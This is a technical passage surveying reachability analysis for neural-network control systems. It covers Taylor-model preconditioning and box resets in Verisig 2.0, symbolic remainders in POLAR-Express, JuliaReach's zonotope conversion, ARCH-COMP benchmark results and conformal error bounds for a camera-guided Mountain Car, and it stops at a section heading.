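The points (a, a + 0.01b), with a and b between −1 and 1, form a thin parallelogram along a diagonal, with an area of 0.04. The smallest axis-aligned box around it measures 2 by 2.02 and has an area of 4.04. A box rotated by 45 degrees measures about 2.84 by 0.014 and has an area of 0.0402, almost the same as the parallelogram.

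To find suitable directions, Ivanov and colleagues split the models of a layer into constants c, linear terms M, higher-order terms N and remainders I. They then factor the matrix of linear terms as M = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R has only zeros below its diagonal. For the thin parallelogram, the columns of M are (1, 1) and (0, 0.01). Q has the columns (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), and R turns a and b into the rotated coordinates

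r₁ = 1.414a + 0.007b
r₂ = 0.007b

The tool now treats the layer's models as one function inside another. The outer function, c + Qr, has no remainder. The inner function gives r in terms of the original variables and contains R, QᵀN (the rotated higher-order terms) and QᵀI (the rotated remainders). The tool expands the sigmoids for the outer function and then substitutes the inner one. Any interval bounds it needs are now on r₁ and r₂, and these fit the set closely.

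The choice of Q considers only the linear terms. Once every variable ranges from −1 to 1, squares and products of variables are never larger in magnitude than the variables, so the linear terms usually contribute most to the over-approximation. If the set is strongly curved, a rotation based on its linear terms may fit less well. The rotation can also add a little over-approximation, because the remainder is a box and, in two dimensions, its bounds in the new directions can be up to √2 times as wide.

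Verisig 2.0 repeats the factorization for every layer and recombines the two functions afterwards. Keeping them separate throughout the network would leave most of the variation in the innermost function, and preconditioning would do little after the first layer.

### Resetting to a box

Remainders can become large over a long run despite preconditioning. Ivanov and colleagues describe classical shrink-wrapping but adopt a simpler method, the box reset, which encloses the whole set, including the remainder, in an axis-aligned box and describes this box with new Taylor models. They report that initial experiments indicated no loss of precision compared with the classical method, but they give no figures.

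Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, a later paper from Ivanov's group, write out the formula. If the i-th state variable lies between lᵢ and hᵢ, its new model is

(lᵢ + hᵢ)/2 + ((hᵢ − lᵢ)/2) · xᵢ

with xᵢ between −1 and 1 and no remainder. Each state variable depends on its own xᵢ and on nothing else.

The example from Neher and colleagues shows how this compares with classical shrink-wrapping. The original set was

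2 + 4x₁ + ½x₁² + [−0.2, 0.2]
1 + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ + [−0.1, 0.1]

Bounding each term separately gives the ranges [−2.2, 6.7] and [−3.1, 5.1], so the reset produces

2.25 + 4.45x₁
1 + 4.1x₂

The original set has an area of about 54.2, including the remainder. Classical shrink-wrapping increases the area to 61.1, and the box reset increases it to 73.0. But the reset needs no matrix inverse, so it still works when the set is too thin for the classical method. It also needs no bounds on derivatives.

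Bünger's counterexamples to the original shrink-wrapping theorem do not affect the box reset. They work because scaling a curved set can leave some of its original points outside the scaled set. The box contains every point of the old set, because each of the point's coordinates lies within the corresponding interval. In his first counterexample, the classical method missed the corner (1, 0.25). The box runs from −1.0052 to 1.0052 in the first coordinate and from −1.9952 to 0.2552 in the second, so it contains this corner and everything the remainder can add to it. This requires only that the tool compute the intervals soundly, rounding outwards where necessary.

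The argument depends on the tool resetting all the state variables together. Suppose the first coordinate is x₂ and the second is x₁, so the set is a full square. If the tool reset only the first coordinate, that coordinate's new model would be x₁, the same as the second's. The two models would then describe only the diagonal of the square, and the computation would miss almost all the reachable states. Resetting both coordinates gives x₁ and x₂, which describe the full square.

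### What a reset discards

A reset preserves the range of each variable but discards the relationships between them. For the thin parallelogram (a, a + 0.01b), it increases the area from 0.04 to 4.04, a factor of 101. It also increases the maximum difference between the two coordinates from 0.01 to 2.01.

The next pass through the network can amplify this loss. Suppose a sigmoid neuron multiplies the difference between the two coordinates by 5. Before the reset, the neuron's input lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and its output between 0.488 and 0.512. After the reset, the input can be anywhere between −10.05 and 10.05, and the output can take almost any value between 0 and 1. The tool then has to allow for control inputs that the real controller would never give in these states.

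The over-approximation error a reset adds therefore depends on the set's shape at that moment. If the set is already an axis-aligned box, the reset adds none. Moore's rotating square, for example, would not grow if the tool reset it only after every second 45-degree turn, when its sides are parallel to the axes again.

Waiting too long to reset also increases the over-approximation error. For example, the linear map from Neumaier's review enlarges a remainder tenfold at each step. Suppose the starting set is a square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, with a remainder of ±10⁻⁶, and no further errors arise. The table gives the half-width of the second coordinate for different numbers of resets.

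| Resets | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set, ignoring the remainder | 7,168 | 7.3 million |
| None | 17,168 | 10¹⁴ |
| One, after step 5 | 47,000 | 48 million |
| One at every step | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

Without resets, the polynomial follows the true set exactly, but by step 10 the remainder is wider than the polynomial's range. A single reset makes the set about 6.6 times too wide, and this factor then stays the same because the old remainder has become part of the polynomial. The reset does not yet give a tighter set after 10 steps, but after 20 the set computed without it is about two million times as wide as the set computed with it. Resetting at every step is the worst choice because it reduces the Taylor models to plain interval analysis, and the whole set, not just the remainder, then grows tenfold at each step.

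Ivanov and colleagues warn that frequent resets discard useful information. In their experiments, the tool resets when a remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the model's total range. The 1% threshold identifies remainders that have become a significant part of the set. The 10⁻⁶ threshold prevents resets for variables that hardly vary, such as the velocity of a car that has just started to move, for which even a negligible remainder could exceed 1% of the range.

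Neither condition accounts for the shape of the set. Two sets with the same ranges and remainders trigger a reset at the same time, even if one is nearly a box and the other a thin diagonal strip. The paper does not compare thresholds. For a later version of Verisig, Geng and colleagues give an example threshold of 10% of the range, which allows remainders to grow larger before the tool discards the relationships between the variables. They do not report how this choice affects the results either.

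### The 2021 comparison

Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig 2.0 with the original Verisig, ReachNN* and NNV on ten benchmarks. For each benchmark, the tools had to determine whether the system reaches a goal region, or stays within a safe one, from every state in a starting box. The plants ranged from systems with two variables to a model racing car whose network receives 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner. The networks had between 16 and 200 neurons per layer. Several benchmarks used more than one network, giving 17 cases in total.

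Verisig 2.0 gave a definite answer in 16 of the cases, and the original Verisig in 11. ReachNN* did so in 9 of the 13 cases it could handle, and NNV in none. NNV works best with ReLU networks, which the comparison did not include. The table shows some of the computing times in seconds.

| Benchmark | Network | Verisig 2.0 (40 cores) | Verisig 2.0 (1 core) | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
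| B2 (two variables) | tanh, 2 × 20 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| B2 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| B5 (three variables) | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| Tora (an oscillator) | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | – |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | Unknown | – |
| Quadrotor | tanh, 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | – |
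| Racing car | tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | – |

(A network of size 2 × 20 has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each.)

The largest speed-ups the paper reports for Verisig 2.0, running on 40 cores, are 21 times over Verisig (on B5 with a sigmoid network) and 268 times over ReachNN* (on Tora with a sigmoid network). Verisig cannot use several cores for one computation, and on a single core Verisig 2.0 was 5.4 times as fast as Verisig on B5. The authors consider the comparison with ReachNN* fair because ReachNN* used a graphics card. Even on one core, Verisig 2.0 was about 160 times as fast as ReachNN* on Tora.

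The racing car gives stronger evidence that the method itself is faster. Verisig 2.0 was 14 times as fast as Verisig there on a single core, and using all 40 cores saved only another four minutes. But the quadrotor took almost as long with Verisig 2.0 on one core as with Verisig, and the small Mountain Car network took longer. Most of the computation in that case is for the plant, so a better method for the network has little effect. On B5 with the sigmoid network, ReachNN* was the fastest tool.

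The Verisig 2.0 paper compares precision using plots of the reachable sets, without giving their sizes as numbers. In these plots, Verisig 2.0's sets are smaller than those of the other tools. The difference is clearest for the wide Mountain Car network, where only Verisig 2.0 kept the sets small enough to prove that the car reaches the goal. Verisig 2.0's remainders also grew much faster with larger networks than with small ones, but the paper cautions that this growth is hard to interpret by itself because it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets.

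B2 with the tanh network was the only case in which Verisig 2.0 returned "Unknown". B2 has just two state variables, and the tool needed only six seconds for the same plant with a sigmoid network. The Verisig 2.0 paper does not explain this result. In *POLAR*, a paper on a competing tool, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) proved the property in three seconds, so the controller does satisfy it, and Verisig 2.0 must have failed because of over-approximation error.

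### What shrink-wrapping contributed

The experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from shrink-wrapping. Verisig 2.0 differs from its predecessor in its preconditioning, shrink-wrapping, data structures and use of several cores, and Ivanov and colleagues did not run it with only one of these features switched off. They attribute the better results on the cruise-control benchmark to preconditioning, which is plausible because that benchmark's controller has more inputs than the controllers in the small benchmarks.

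The Verisig 2.0 paper cites the first small benchmark, B1, as showing the benefit of shrink-wrapping, because the sets from ReachNN* eventually start to grow quickly there and those from Verisig 2.0 do not. Shrink-wrapping should produce this pattern, but ReachNN* also approximates the network in a completely different way, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. A direct test would compare the sizes of the sets from Verisig 2.0 with resets, without them, and with the classical method in place of the box.

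Other groups' experiments suggest the limits of the combined method. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, reran Verisig 2.0 on largely the same benchmarks. Verisig 2.0's sets were almost the same as those of their own tool on the low-dimensional benchmarks but much larger on some of the others. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, Huang and colleagues found that Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute the first three steps. At the fourth, the remainders of the network's outputs reached 10¹⁵. Resetting the plant's state between steps cannot prevent remainders from growing like this within a single pass through the network.

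The box reset also becomes less suitable as the number of variables increases. If the thin parallelogram is extended to six dimensions, so that five coordinates each stay within 0.01 of the first, the box's volume is 101⁵ (about ten billion) times that of the set. This is an extreme example, but Le and colleagues likewise write that the method is only useful for systems with few dimensions.

### Use since 2021

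In 2025, Waite and colleagues applied Verisig to the camera-guided Mountain Car and removed redundant branches at its resets. Later that year, Geng and colleagues extended this work to a model racing car.

Le and colleagues used the tool in 2026 for controllers that contain no neural network. These controllers choose their actions by gradient descent, which means that they start with a plan of zeros and improve it in small steps until the predicted cost is low. The planned actions become additional variables, so a box reset of the whole system would discard too much. The authors therefore reset the plant's state as before but treat the planned actions differently. If a planned action has the model p + [l, h], they replace it with

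p + (l + h)/2 + ((h − l)/2) · z

where z is a new variable between −1 and 1. The polynomial p remains unchanged, so the planned action keeps its relationship to the plant's state, and the range of the model does not grow. The price is an extra variable for each planned action. Before the tool can repeat the procedure or pass the control input to the plant, it has to remove these variables again by bounding all the terms that contain them and returning the bounds to the remainder.

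When Verisig 2.0 ran without the new form of shrink-wrapping on a cart that balances a pole, the computed sets diverged after the cart reversed direction. The paper concludes that verification would not have been possible without it. With shrink-wrapping and a second technique that keeps some remainders in symbolic form, the tool followed the system for 50 control steps. This took almost five and a half hours on one core for a range of starting positions only 0.1 millimetres wide.

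## Other ways to limit accumulated error: POLAR-Express and JuliaReach

A box reset happens after the remainder has already grown large, and it discards the relationships between the state variables. The verification tools POLAR-Express and JuliaReach limit error at different points in the loop. POLAR-Express slows the growth of remainders inside the network. JuliaReach keeps the plant's Taylor model unchanged and passes a zonotope, rather than the Taylor model, through the network.

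### Symbolic remainders in POLAR-Express

Like Verisig 2.0, POLAR-Express passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to the first layer have remainder I₁. Let W₁ be the layer's weight matrix and Q₁ the matrix of linear coefficients of the polynomials that replace its activation functions. The linear part of the layer turns I₁ into Q₁W₁I₁. The higher-order terms and the approximation errors add another interval, J₁.

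I₁ is a box, but Q₁W₁I₁ is usually a tilted shape. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic puts a new box around it before the next layer, so the wrapping effect occurs from layer to layer as well as from step to step. POLAR-Express stores the original box and the matrix Q₁W₁ separately instead. After the second layer, the remainder is

J₂ + Q₂W₂J₁ + Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I₁

The tool multiplies the matrices together before applying the product to the box. Wang and colleagues call these stored terms symbolic remainders.

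For example, suppose every layer has two neurons, the matrix QW always has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both inputs start with a remainder of ±0.1. Boxing after every layer doubles the remainder each time, so it reaches ±1.6 after four layers. The product of two of these matrices, however, simply doubles both coordinates, and the product of four multiplies them by 4. With symbolic remainders, the result is therefore ±0.4, a quarter as wide. (This leaves out the new errors J from each layer, which the method cannot remove.)

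For each earlier layer, the tool stores an interval for every neuron and the product of all the matrices since that layer. It still needs an interval bound at every layer to get the range of each neuron's input, but it computes each bound from the stored intervals rather than from the previous bound. Each new layer requires updating all the stored products, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. A network with three hidden layers needs six updates and one with five needs 15, which is a modest amount of computation for controllers of this size.

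Symbolic remainders last for only one pass through the network. At the output, POLAR-Express adds up all the terms and returns an ordinary interval, which then enters the plant's equations and can wrap from one control step to the next. The polynomial part carries over between steps and still gives the current state as a function of the starting state, a link that shrink-wrapping gives up. Wang and colleagues prove that inserting a particular starting state into the polynomial and adding the remainder gives a box containing the state that the system actually reaches from there.

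The choice of polynomial for each neuron also affects the remainder. POLAR-Express tries both a Taylor polynomial and a Bernstein polynomial, which it builds from the function's values at evenly spaced points. It substitutes the input model into both and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder. It cannot choose before substituting, because a polynomial that fits the neuron more closely may enlarge the input's remainder more.

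Bernstein polynomials also let the tool handle ReLU neurons, which Verisig 2.0 cannot. Between −1 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 for a ReLU neuron is the straight line (x + 1)/2. It lies above the true function by at most 0.5, at x = 0, so moving the line down by half that amount gives a remainder of ±0.25. The polynomial of degree 2, (x + 1)²/4, has a maximum gap of 0.25, so shifting it the same way gives a remainder of ±0.125. On one small benchmark, this treatment of ReLU neurons gave tighter sets than the tool's predecessor, POLAR, and reduced the computing time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

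### Taylor models and zonotopes in JuliaReach

JuliaReach, a toolbox written in Julia, uses Taylor models for the plant, because they suit its smooth equations, and zonotopes for the neural network, because they can be propagated through it quickly, even if it has ReLU neurons. The difficulty is converting between the two at every control step. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes how to do this without reducing the sets to boxes.

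To convert a Taylor model to a zonotope, the tool keeps the linear terms and encloses the rest in a box. Their example is the set

1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²
1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The constants and linear terms give a centre at (1.7, 1.2) and the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, which is the same as 0.3 ± 0.3. The tool therefore moves the centre to (2.0, 1.5) and adds the generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). If the Taylor model had a remainder, it would go into these last two generators as well.

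This step discards the dependence between x₁ and its square. In the original set, the first coordinate is never below about 1.20, because x₁² can be zero only if x₁ is zero too. In the zonotope, the two vary independently, so the first coordinate can be as low as 0.8. The upper bound is 3.2 in both sets.

The tool then propagates the zonotope through the network and obtains another zonotope that contains all possible control inputs. To convert this back, it needs a zonotope with exactly two generators per dimension, half of them parallel to the axes. Schilling and colleagues call this a structured zonotope. Its axis-parallel generators become the remainder and the others become linear terms, so the conversion is exact. The zonotope above, for instance, becomes

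2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + [−0.3, 0.3]
1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + [−0.3, 0.3]

The network's output usually has more generators than this, so the tool first shortens the list by order reduction.

JuliaReach converts only the control inputs back. For the plant's state, it reuses the Taylor model it had before evaluating the network, with all its nonlinear terms, and attaches the new control inputs to it. This keeps the relationships between the state variables, which a box reset discards, but loses the relationship between the state and the control inputs because the inputs have their own variables.

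Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller computes u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The controller halves every state, so the true range is ±0.5. In JuliaReach's form, the state is s₁ and the control input is 0.5s₂, where s₁ and s₂ vary independently between −1 and 1. Their sum ranges over ±1.5, so the computed set grows while the true set shrinks. A Taylor model passed through the network would give s₁ − 0.5s₁ = 0.5s₁, the correct range. The over-approximation is smaller when a single control step changes the state only slightly, or when the tool splits the initial set and analyses each piece separately. With ten equal pieces, the combined range in this example is ±0.6.

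### Results from 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Schilling and colleagues published tests of JuliaReach on problems from a 2021 competition, all with ReLU controllers. Their main case is a unicycle that must reach a small target region after 10 seconds, or 50 control steps. Starting from the whole initial set, JuliaReach almost proved this, but the computed range of one coordinate extended slightly beyond the target. Splitting the initial set into 24 boxes allowed JuliaReach to complete the proof in 93 seconds. Sherlock needed no splitting because it approximates the network with a polynomial, which lets it track how the control input depends on the state. It took 526 seconds, partly because it repeats its analysis for each output of the network.

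TORA is a cart on a spring that a swinging weight has to steady. JuliaReach had to split heavily on this problem and took 2,040 seconds, while Sherlock took 30. For a double pendulum and an airplane with 12 state variables, JuliaReach finished in 4 and 29 seconds, but Sherlock's sets diverged before the end of the run. The authors had to change the controllers' output layers to include Sherlock in these last two tests.

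They did not include Verisig 2.0, but Wang and colleagues did in 2023, when they compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on a six-core computer. They tuned every tool for each benchmark, aiming for sets of similar size, then compared computing times. The table gives some of these times, in seconds, for the three tools discussed here.

| Benchmark | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
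| B2 (sigmoid) | 0.5 | 6.5 | Unknown |
| B5 (tanh) | 4.2 | 74 | Unknown |
| Mountain Car | 3.1 | 70 | – |
| Cruise control | 2.8 | 1,980 | Unknown |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 8.6 | Unknown | 20 |
| Spacecraft docking | 46 | Unknown | 37 |
| Quadrotor (12 variables) | 529 | Unknown | Unknown |

POLAR-Express was about 22 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 on Mountain Car and about 700 times as fast on cruise control. It was the only one of the three tools to verify the quadrotor. JuliaReach and Verisig 2.0 lose different information, and they failed on different benchmarks. JuliaReach failed on B2, B5 and cruise control, and Verisig 2.0 failed on attitude control and docking.

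This is good evidence that POLAR-Express is the stronger tool on these problems, but weaker evidence that symbolic remainders are the reason. The comparison doesn't include a run of POLAR-Express without them, and the tools also differ in their polynomials, software and use of multiple cores. POLAR-Express's developers also chose the settings for all the competing tools. JuliaReach's times come from its first run on each problem, which includes start-up time that its default measurement leaves out. It took 16 to 21 seconds on every small benchmark.

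The comparison also exposed an error in CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich. Its computed sets for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated runs, so they were not over-approximations. CORA's developers confirmed a bug, which can invalidate the computed sets even when the underlying method is sound. The published results come from a corrected version.

### The annual competition

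Since 2019, tool developers have tested their programs on shared benchmarks in an annual "friendly competition" known as ARCH-COMP, which has a category for neural-network control systems (AINNCS). Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give the results of five tools on 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published in July 2026, cover the same 12 benchmarks with four tools:

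- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which add curved terms to ordinary zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions and combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the plant.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes.
- JuliaReach uses the method described above.

NNV was the fifth tool in 2025. Verisig and POLAR-Express did not take part in either year, so the competition provides no current comparison with the box reset or symbolic remainders.

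The table covers three benchmarks. In TORA, the cart and its weight must stay within fixed limits for 20 seconds. The double pendulum must do so for one second, and the quadrotor must climb to a given height and stay there. Times are in seconds, and "boxes" is the number of pieces into which a tool split the initial set.

| Benchmark | Tool | Boxes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (ReLU controller) | CORA | no split reported | 9.7 | 9.0 |
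| | CROWN-Reach | 12 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| | JuliaReach | 240 | 232 | 66 |
| | NNV | no split reported | 25 | – |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | CORA | no split reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 | 67 |
| | JuliaReach | 72 | 2,399 | 825 |
| | NNV | – | Unknown | – |
| Quadrotor | CORA | no split reported | 30 | 33 |
| | CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
| | JuliaReach | – | Unknown | Unknown |
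| | NNV | – | Unknown | – |

No tool is best on all three. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, but could not verify the double pendulum. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's property only for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume. In several cases, a tool succeeded because it used splitting, which required many separate computations.

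Long runs remain difficult. In the CartPole benchmark, a cart has to balance a pole, and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which makes 500 control steps. Only CORA verified it, in 227 seconds, after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in every dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of the control steps makes the computed sets too large for the other tools. No tool has verified the competition's spacecraft docking problem in full, although CORA's simulations look stable while its reachable set explodes. (Wang and colleagues' version of this problem starts from a much smaller range of positions.)

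### Why the timings do not isolate a technique

All the tools in the competition run on the same server, which removes one source of differences. But the organisers say they do not aim to rank the tools, and they warn that the efficiency of the programming languages affects the times. CORA and NNV run in MATLAB, JuliaReach in Julia, and CROWN-Reach partly on graphics processors. Each team also sets its own parameters, often separately for each benchmark.

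JuliaReach's run time changed without a new method. For TORA, it used the same 240 boxes and settings in both years, but its time fell by a factor of 3.5 because its developers had rewritten the underlying software for Taylor models. On a robot navigation benchmark, its time rose from 5.2 to 7.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach can analyse its boxes in parallel, whereas JuliaReach analyses them one at a time, so the number of boxes doesn't directly determine run time.

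The fastest tool, immrax, treats the network as adjusting the control input continuously, while the other tools hold the input constant between sampling times. In 2026, immrax finished the cruise-control benchmark in 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for the others. For a single pendulum, it found a run that violates the requirement, while the other three tools proved that the requirement holds. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

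The controller affects how hard verification is at least as much as the tool does. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size that steer the same robot, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single states to make it more robust. CORA verified this controller in 2.3 seconds. It took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary one and had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the set-trained controller and 640 for the ordinary one.

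The competition reports contain no test that isolates a single technique by running one tool on one controller with only that technique changed. They also show the reachable sets only as plots, so they do not give the over-approximation error that came with each tool's speed.

### Chebyshev polynomials and the limits of a better approximation

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, November 2026) compares two methods that differ only in the polynomials they use to approximate functions such as the sigmoid. Both store sets as polynomial zonotopes. One uses Taylor polynomials, which match the function as closely as possible at the centre of the range, while the other uses Chebyshev polynomials, which match it at points spread over the whole range.

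The difference matters when the range is wide. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only within a distance of π, so beyond that a higher degree makes the approximation worse. The table gives the largest error between −4 and 4 for Taylor polynomials and for Bernstein polynomials, which POLAR-Express can use.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
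| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In a closed loop, the effect depends on the size of the sets. On TORA with a sigmoid controller and the competition's initial set, the two methods agreed to eight significant digits because the ranges inside the network were narrow. Xie and Alanwar then enlarged the initial set until the computation failed. With degree-4 polynomials, the Taylor method failed at 76 times the original width, and doubling its degree did not help. The Chebyshev method failed at 102 times the original width.

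A run at 82 times the original width shows how the error accumulated. For the first five control steps, the Taylor sets were at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev sets. The ratio rose to 1.7 at step 7, 2.2 at step 8 and 3.6 at step 9. At step 10, the Taylor set was 196 wide and the computation failed, while the Chebyshev set was no more than 16 wide, about eight times the width of the true set.

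The gain was smaller in most other systems. Given the same information about a function's derivatives, the error bound for a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 4 is 16 times smaller than for a Taylor polynomial. But in tests with a pendulum and two kinds of damped oscillator, the Chebyshev method could handle initial sets only 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor method could. An early version of the experiments had shown larger gains, which shrank once the Taylor method used tighter error bounds.

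Xie and Alanwar attribute this limit to boxing, since both methods enclose part of the set in a new box at every step. In one of the oscillators, the true sets shrink towards a point, but at degree 8 and above both computations diverge once the box is about 1 wide. A better polynomial reduces the error added at each step, but not the growth caused by boxing it. They also compared their Taylor method on a pendulum with TMJets, which JuliaReach uses for the plant. Shrink-wrapping in TMJets helped only where the motion was nearly linear. For larger swings, their method could handle initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as TMJets could, although TMJets has the harder task of covering the continuous motion and theirs treats only discrete steps. To remove the limit, they propose carrying the error forward in rotated coordinates, as in the QR method, but leave this to future work.

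## Removing redundant branches in a camera-guided car

A reset discards information but leaves the tool with a plain box, and checking whether another set lies inside a box is easy. Waite and colleagues used this to delete redundant branches in their Mountain Car study, presented at the International Conference on Neuro-symbolic Systems in May 2025.

The car's controller is a small network from earlier work by Ivanov and others, who had already proved that it drives the car to the top of the hill when it receives the exact position and velocity. Waite and colleagues replaced the exact position with an estimate p̂ from a camera image, so the thrust now depends on two networks:

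p̂ₜ = nn(image of the car at pₜ)
uₜ = h(p̂ₜ, vₜ)

where nn is the image network and h the controller. The car's equations of motion stay the same. The controller still receives the exact velocity, because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving.

The image network is a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. Its developers trained it on images with different levels of contrast, but in the study it receives blurred images, in which two fainter copies of the scene, shifted slightly to the left and right, overlie the original. Because the training images had no such blur, the differences in the network's errors across the valley are more apparent.

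To follow the reachable set through the camera, a reachability tool would need a model of how each of an image's 240,000 pixels depends on the car's position. Waite and colleagues avoid this by treating the position estimate as the true position plus an unknown error, so the tool needs only a bound on the error.

### An error bound for each region

No one can prove a worst-case bound for the image network, so the study uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a bound from past errors. Suppose N earlier runs each produced one error score, and a new run comes from the same source. The new score is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 scores. If the N earlier scores are sorted in increasing order, the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is therefore at least as large as the new score with probability at least 1 − α.

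For each of the M regions, Waite and colleagues score a run by its largest error at any time step it spends there. They use one score per region rather than treating each step as a separate observation because the errors within a run depend on one another. A bound on this score covers all the run's steps in that region.

For an overall confidence of 95%, the error bound in each of the M regions may fail with probability at most 0.05/M. The probability that at least one bound fails is then at most the sum of these probabilities, 5%. If none fails, the error stays within its bound at every step, and the reachable sets for all 90 steps contain the car.

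The study uses 1,500 simulated runs to set the bounds. With two regions, the bound for a region that every run visits is the 37th-largest score. With seven regions it is the tenth-largest, so adding regions moves the bounds closer to the most extreme errors. A separate bound for each of the 90 steps would not have worked, because each step could fail with probability at most 0.05/90, and conformal prediction gives a finite bound at that level only with at least 1,799 runs.

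A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, used 500 other runs to choose the borders between the regions. It searched for borders that gave small error bounds, with more weight on regions the car visits often and on the early steps of a run. The weight falls by 10% per step, so an error at step 10 counts about a third as much as one at the start.

With six regions, this early weighting cut the average computing time from 12,231 seconds to 3,323 seconds. The placement of the borders also affected the width of the largest set, which was 0.203 with seven regions of equal width and 0.115 with the optimised regions. With one region for the whole valley, the largest set was 0.939 wide, more than half the range of positions that the model allows.

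Geng and colleagues later checked such bounds on 2,000 further runs. Their largest set sizes match those of the original study to three decimals, so they appear to have used the same regions. Between 94.7% and 95.4% of the runs stayed within the bounds, depending on the number of regions, about as expected for a 95% guarantee.

The 95% guarantee applies to starting positions drawn from the full range, −0.55 to −0.45. The published times and set sizes come from computations that start in the middle fifth of this range, −0.51 to −0.49, which is cut into 200 slices. If all the failures fell in that fifth, up to 25% of the runs starting there could exceed the bounds, though nothing suggests that this occurs. Waite and colleagues also computed reachable sets for the full range with their best bounds.

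### How borders create branches

Verisig attaches each region's guard and reset to a transition between the plant and the controller. Seven regions give seven transitions at every step, and the tool must follow each one whose guard intersects the current reachable set.

To follow a transition, the tool has to cut out the part of the set that satisfies the guard, and the result is usually not a Taylor model. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, describe a way around this called domain contraction. The tool leaves the polynomial alone and shrinks its domain, removing only values that cannot satisfy the guard. (The same three researchers wrote Flow*, the tool that Ivanov and colleagues combined with their own code in Verisig 2.0.)

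For example, let the position be

p = −0.50 + 0.02s + [−0.002, 0.002]

with s between −1 and 1, and let the border be at −0.50. A state can lie to the left of the border only if s is at most 0.1, and to the right only if s is at least −0.1. The left branch therefore keeps the values from −1 to 0.1 and the right branch those from −0.1 to 1. Both branches contain the values between −0.1 and 0.1, so they overlap from the start.

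Later steps can increase the overlap until one branch lies entirely inside the other. This tends to happen when a set has almost finished crossing a border. The piece left behind is thin, and if the larger piece also has the larger measurement error, it spreads out faster and can cover the thin one.

A two-region example with the car's actual equations of motion shows this. The error is at most 0.01 to the left of −0.50 and at most 0.05 to the right. The rule u = 20(p̂ + 0.5), limited to values between −1 and 1, replaces the neural controller. The set contains positions from −0.501 to −0.492 and velocities from 0.009 to 0.011, so the car is moving right and most of the set has already crossed −0.50.

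The tool splits the set at −0.50. In the left branch, the measured position lies between −0.511 and −0.490, and the thrust between −0.22 and 0.20. In the right branch, the measured position lies between −0.550 and −0.442, and the thrust between −1 and 1. The table shows the next two steps, with each quantity bounded by an interval. Both branches are to the right of the border after the first step, so neither splits again.

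| | Left branch: position | Left branch: velocity | Right branch: position | Right branch: velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the split | −0.501 to −0.500 | 0.0090 to 0.0110 | −0.500 to −0.492 | 0.0090 to 0.0110 |
| One step later | −0.492 to −0.489 | 0.0085 to 0.0111 | −0.491 to −0.481 | 0.0073 to 0.0123 |
| Two steps later | −0.4835 to −0.4779 | 0.0070 to 0.0124 | −0.4837 to −0.4687 | 0.0057 to 0.0136 |

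After one step, the left branch still extends 0.001 further left than the right branch. But the right branch now includes slower cars, because its thrust was more uncertain, and these fall behind during the second step. The right branch's box then contains the whole left branch. The right branch is now the parent and the left branch its child, so following the child any further would be redundant.

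### Why the parent must be a box

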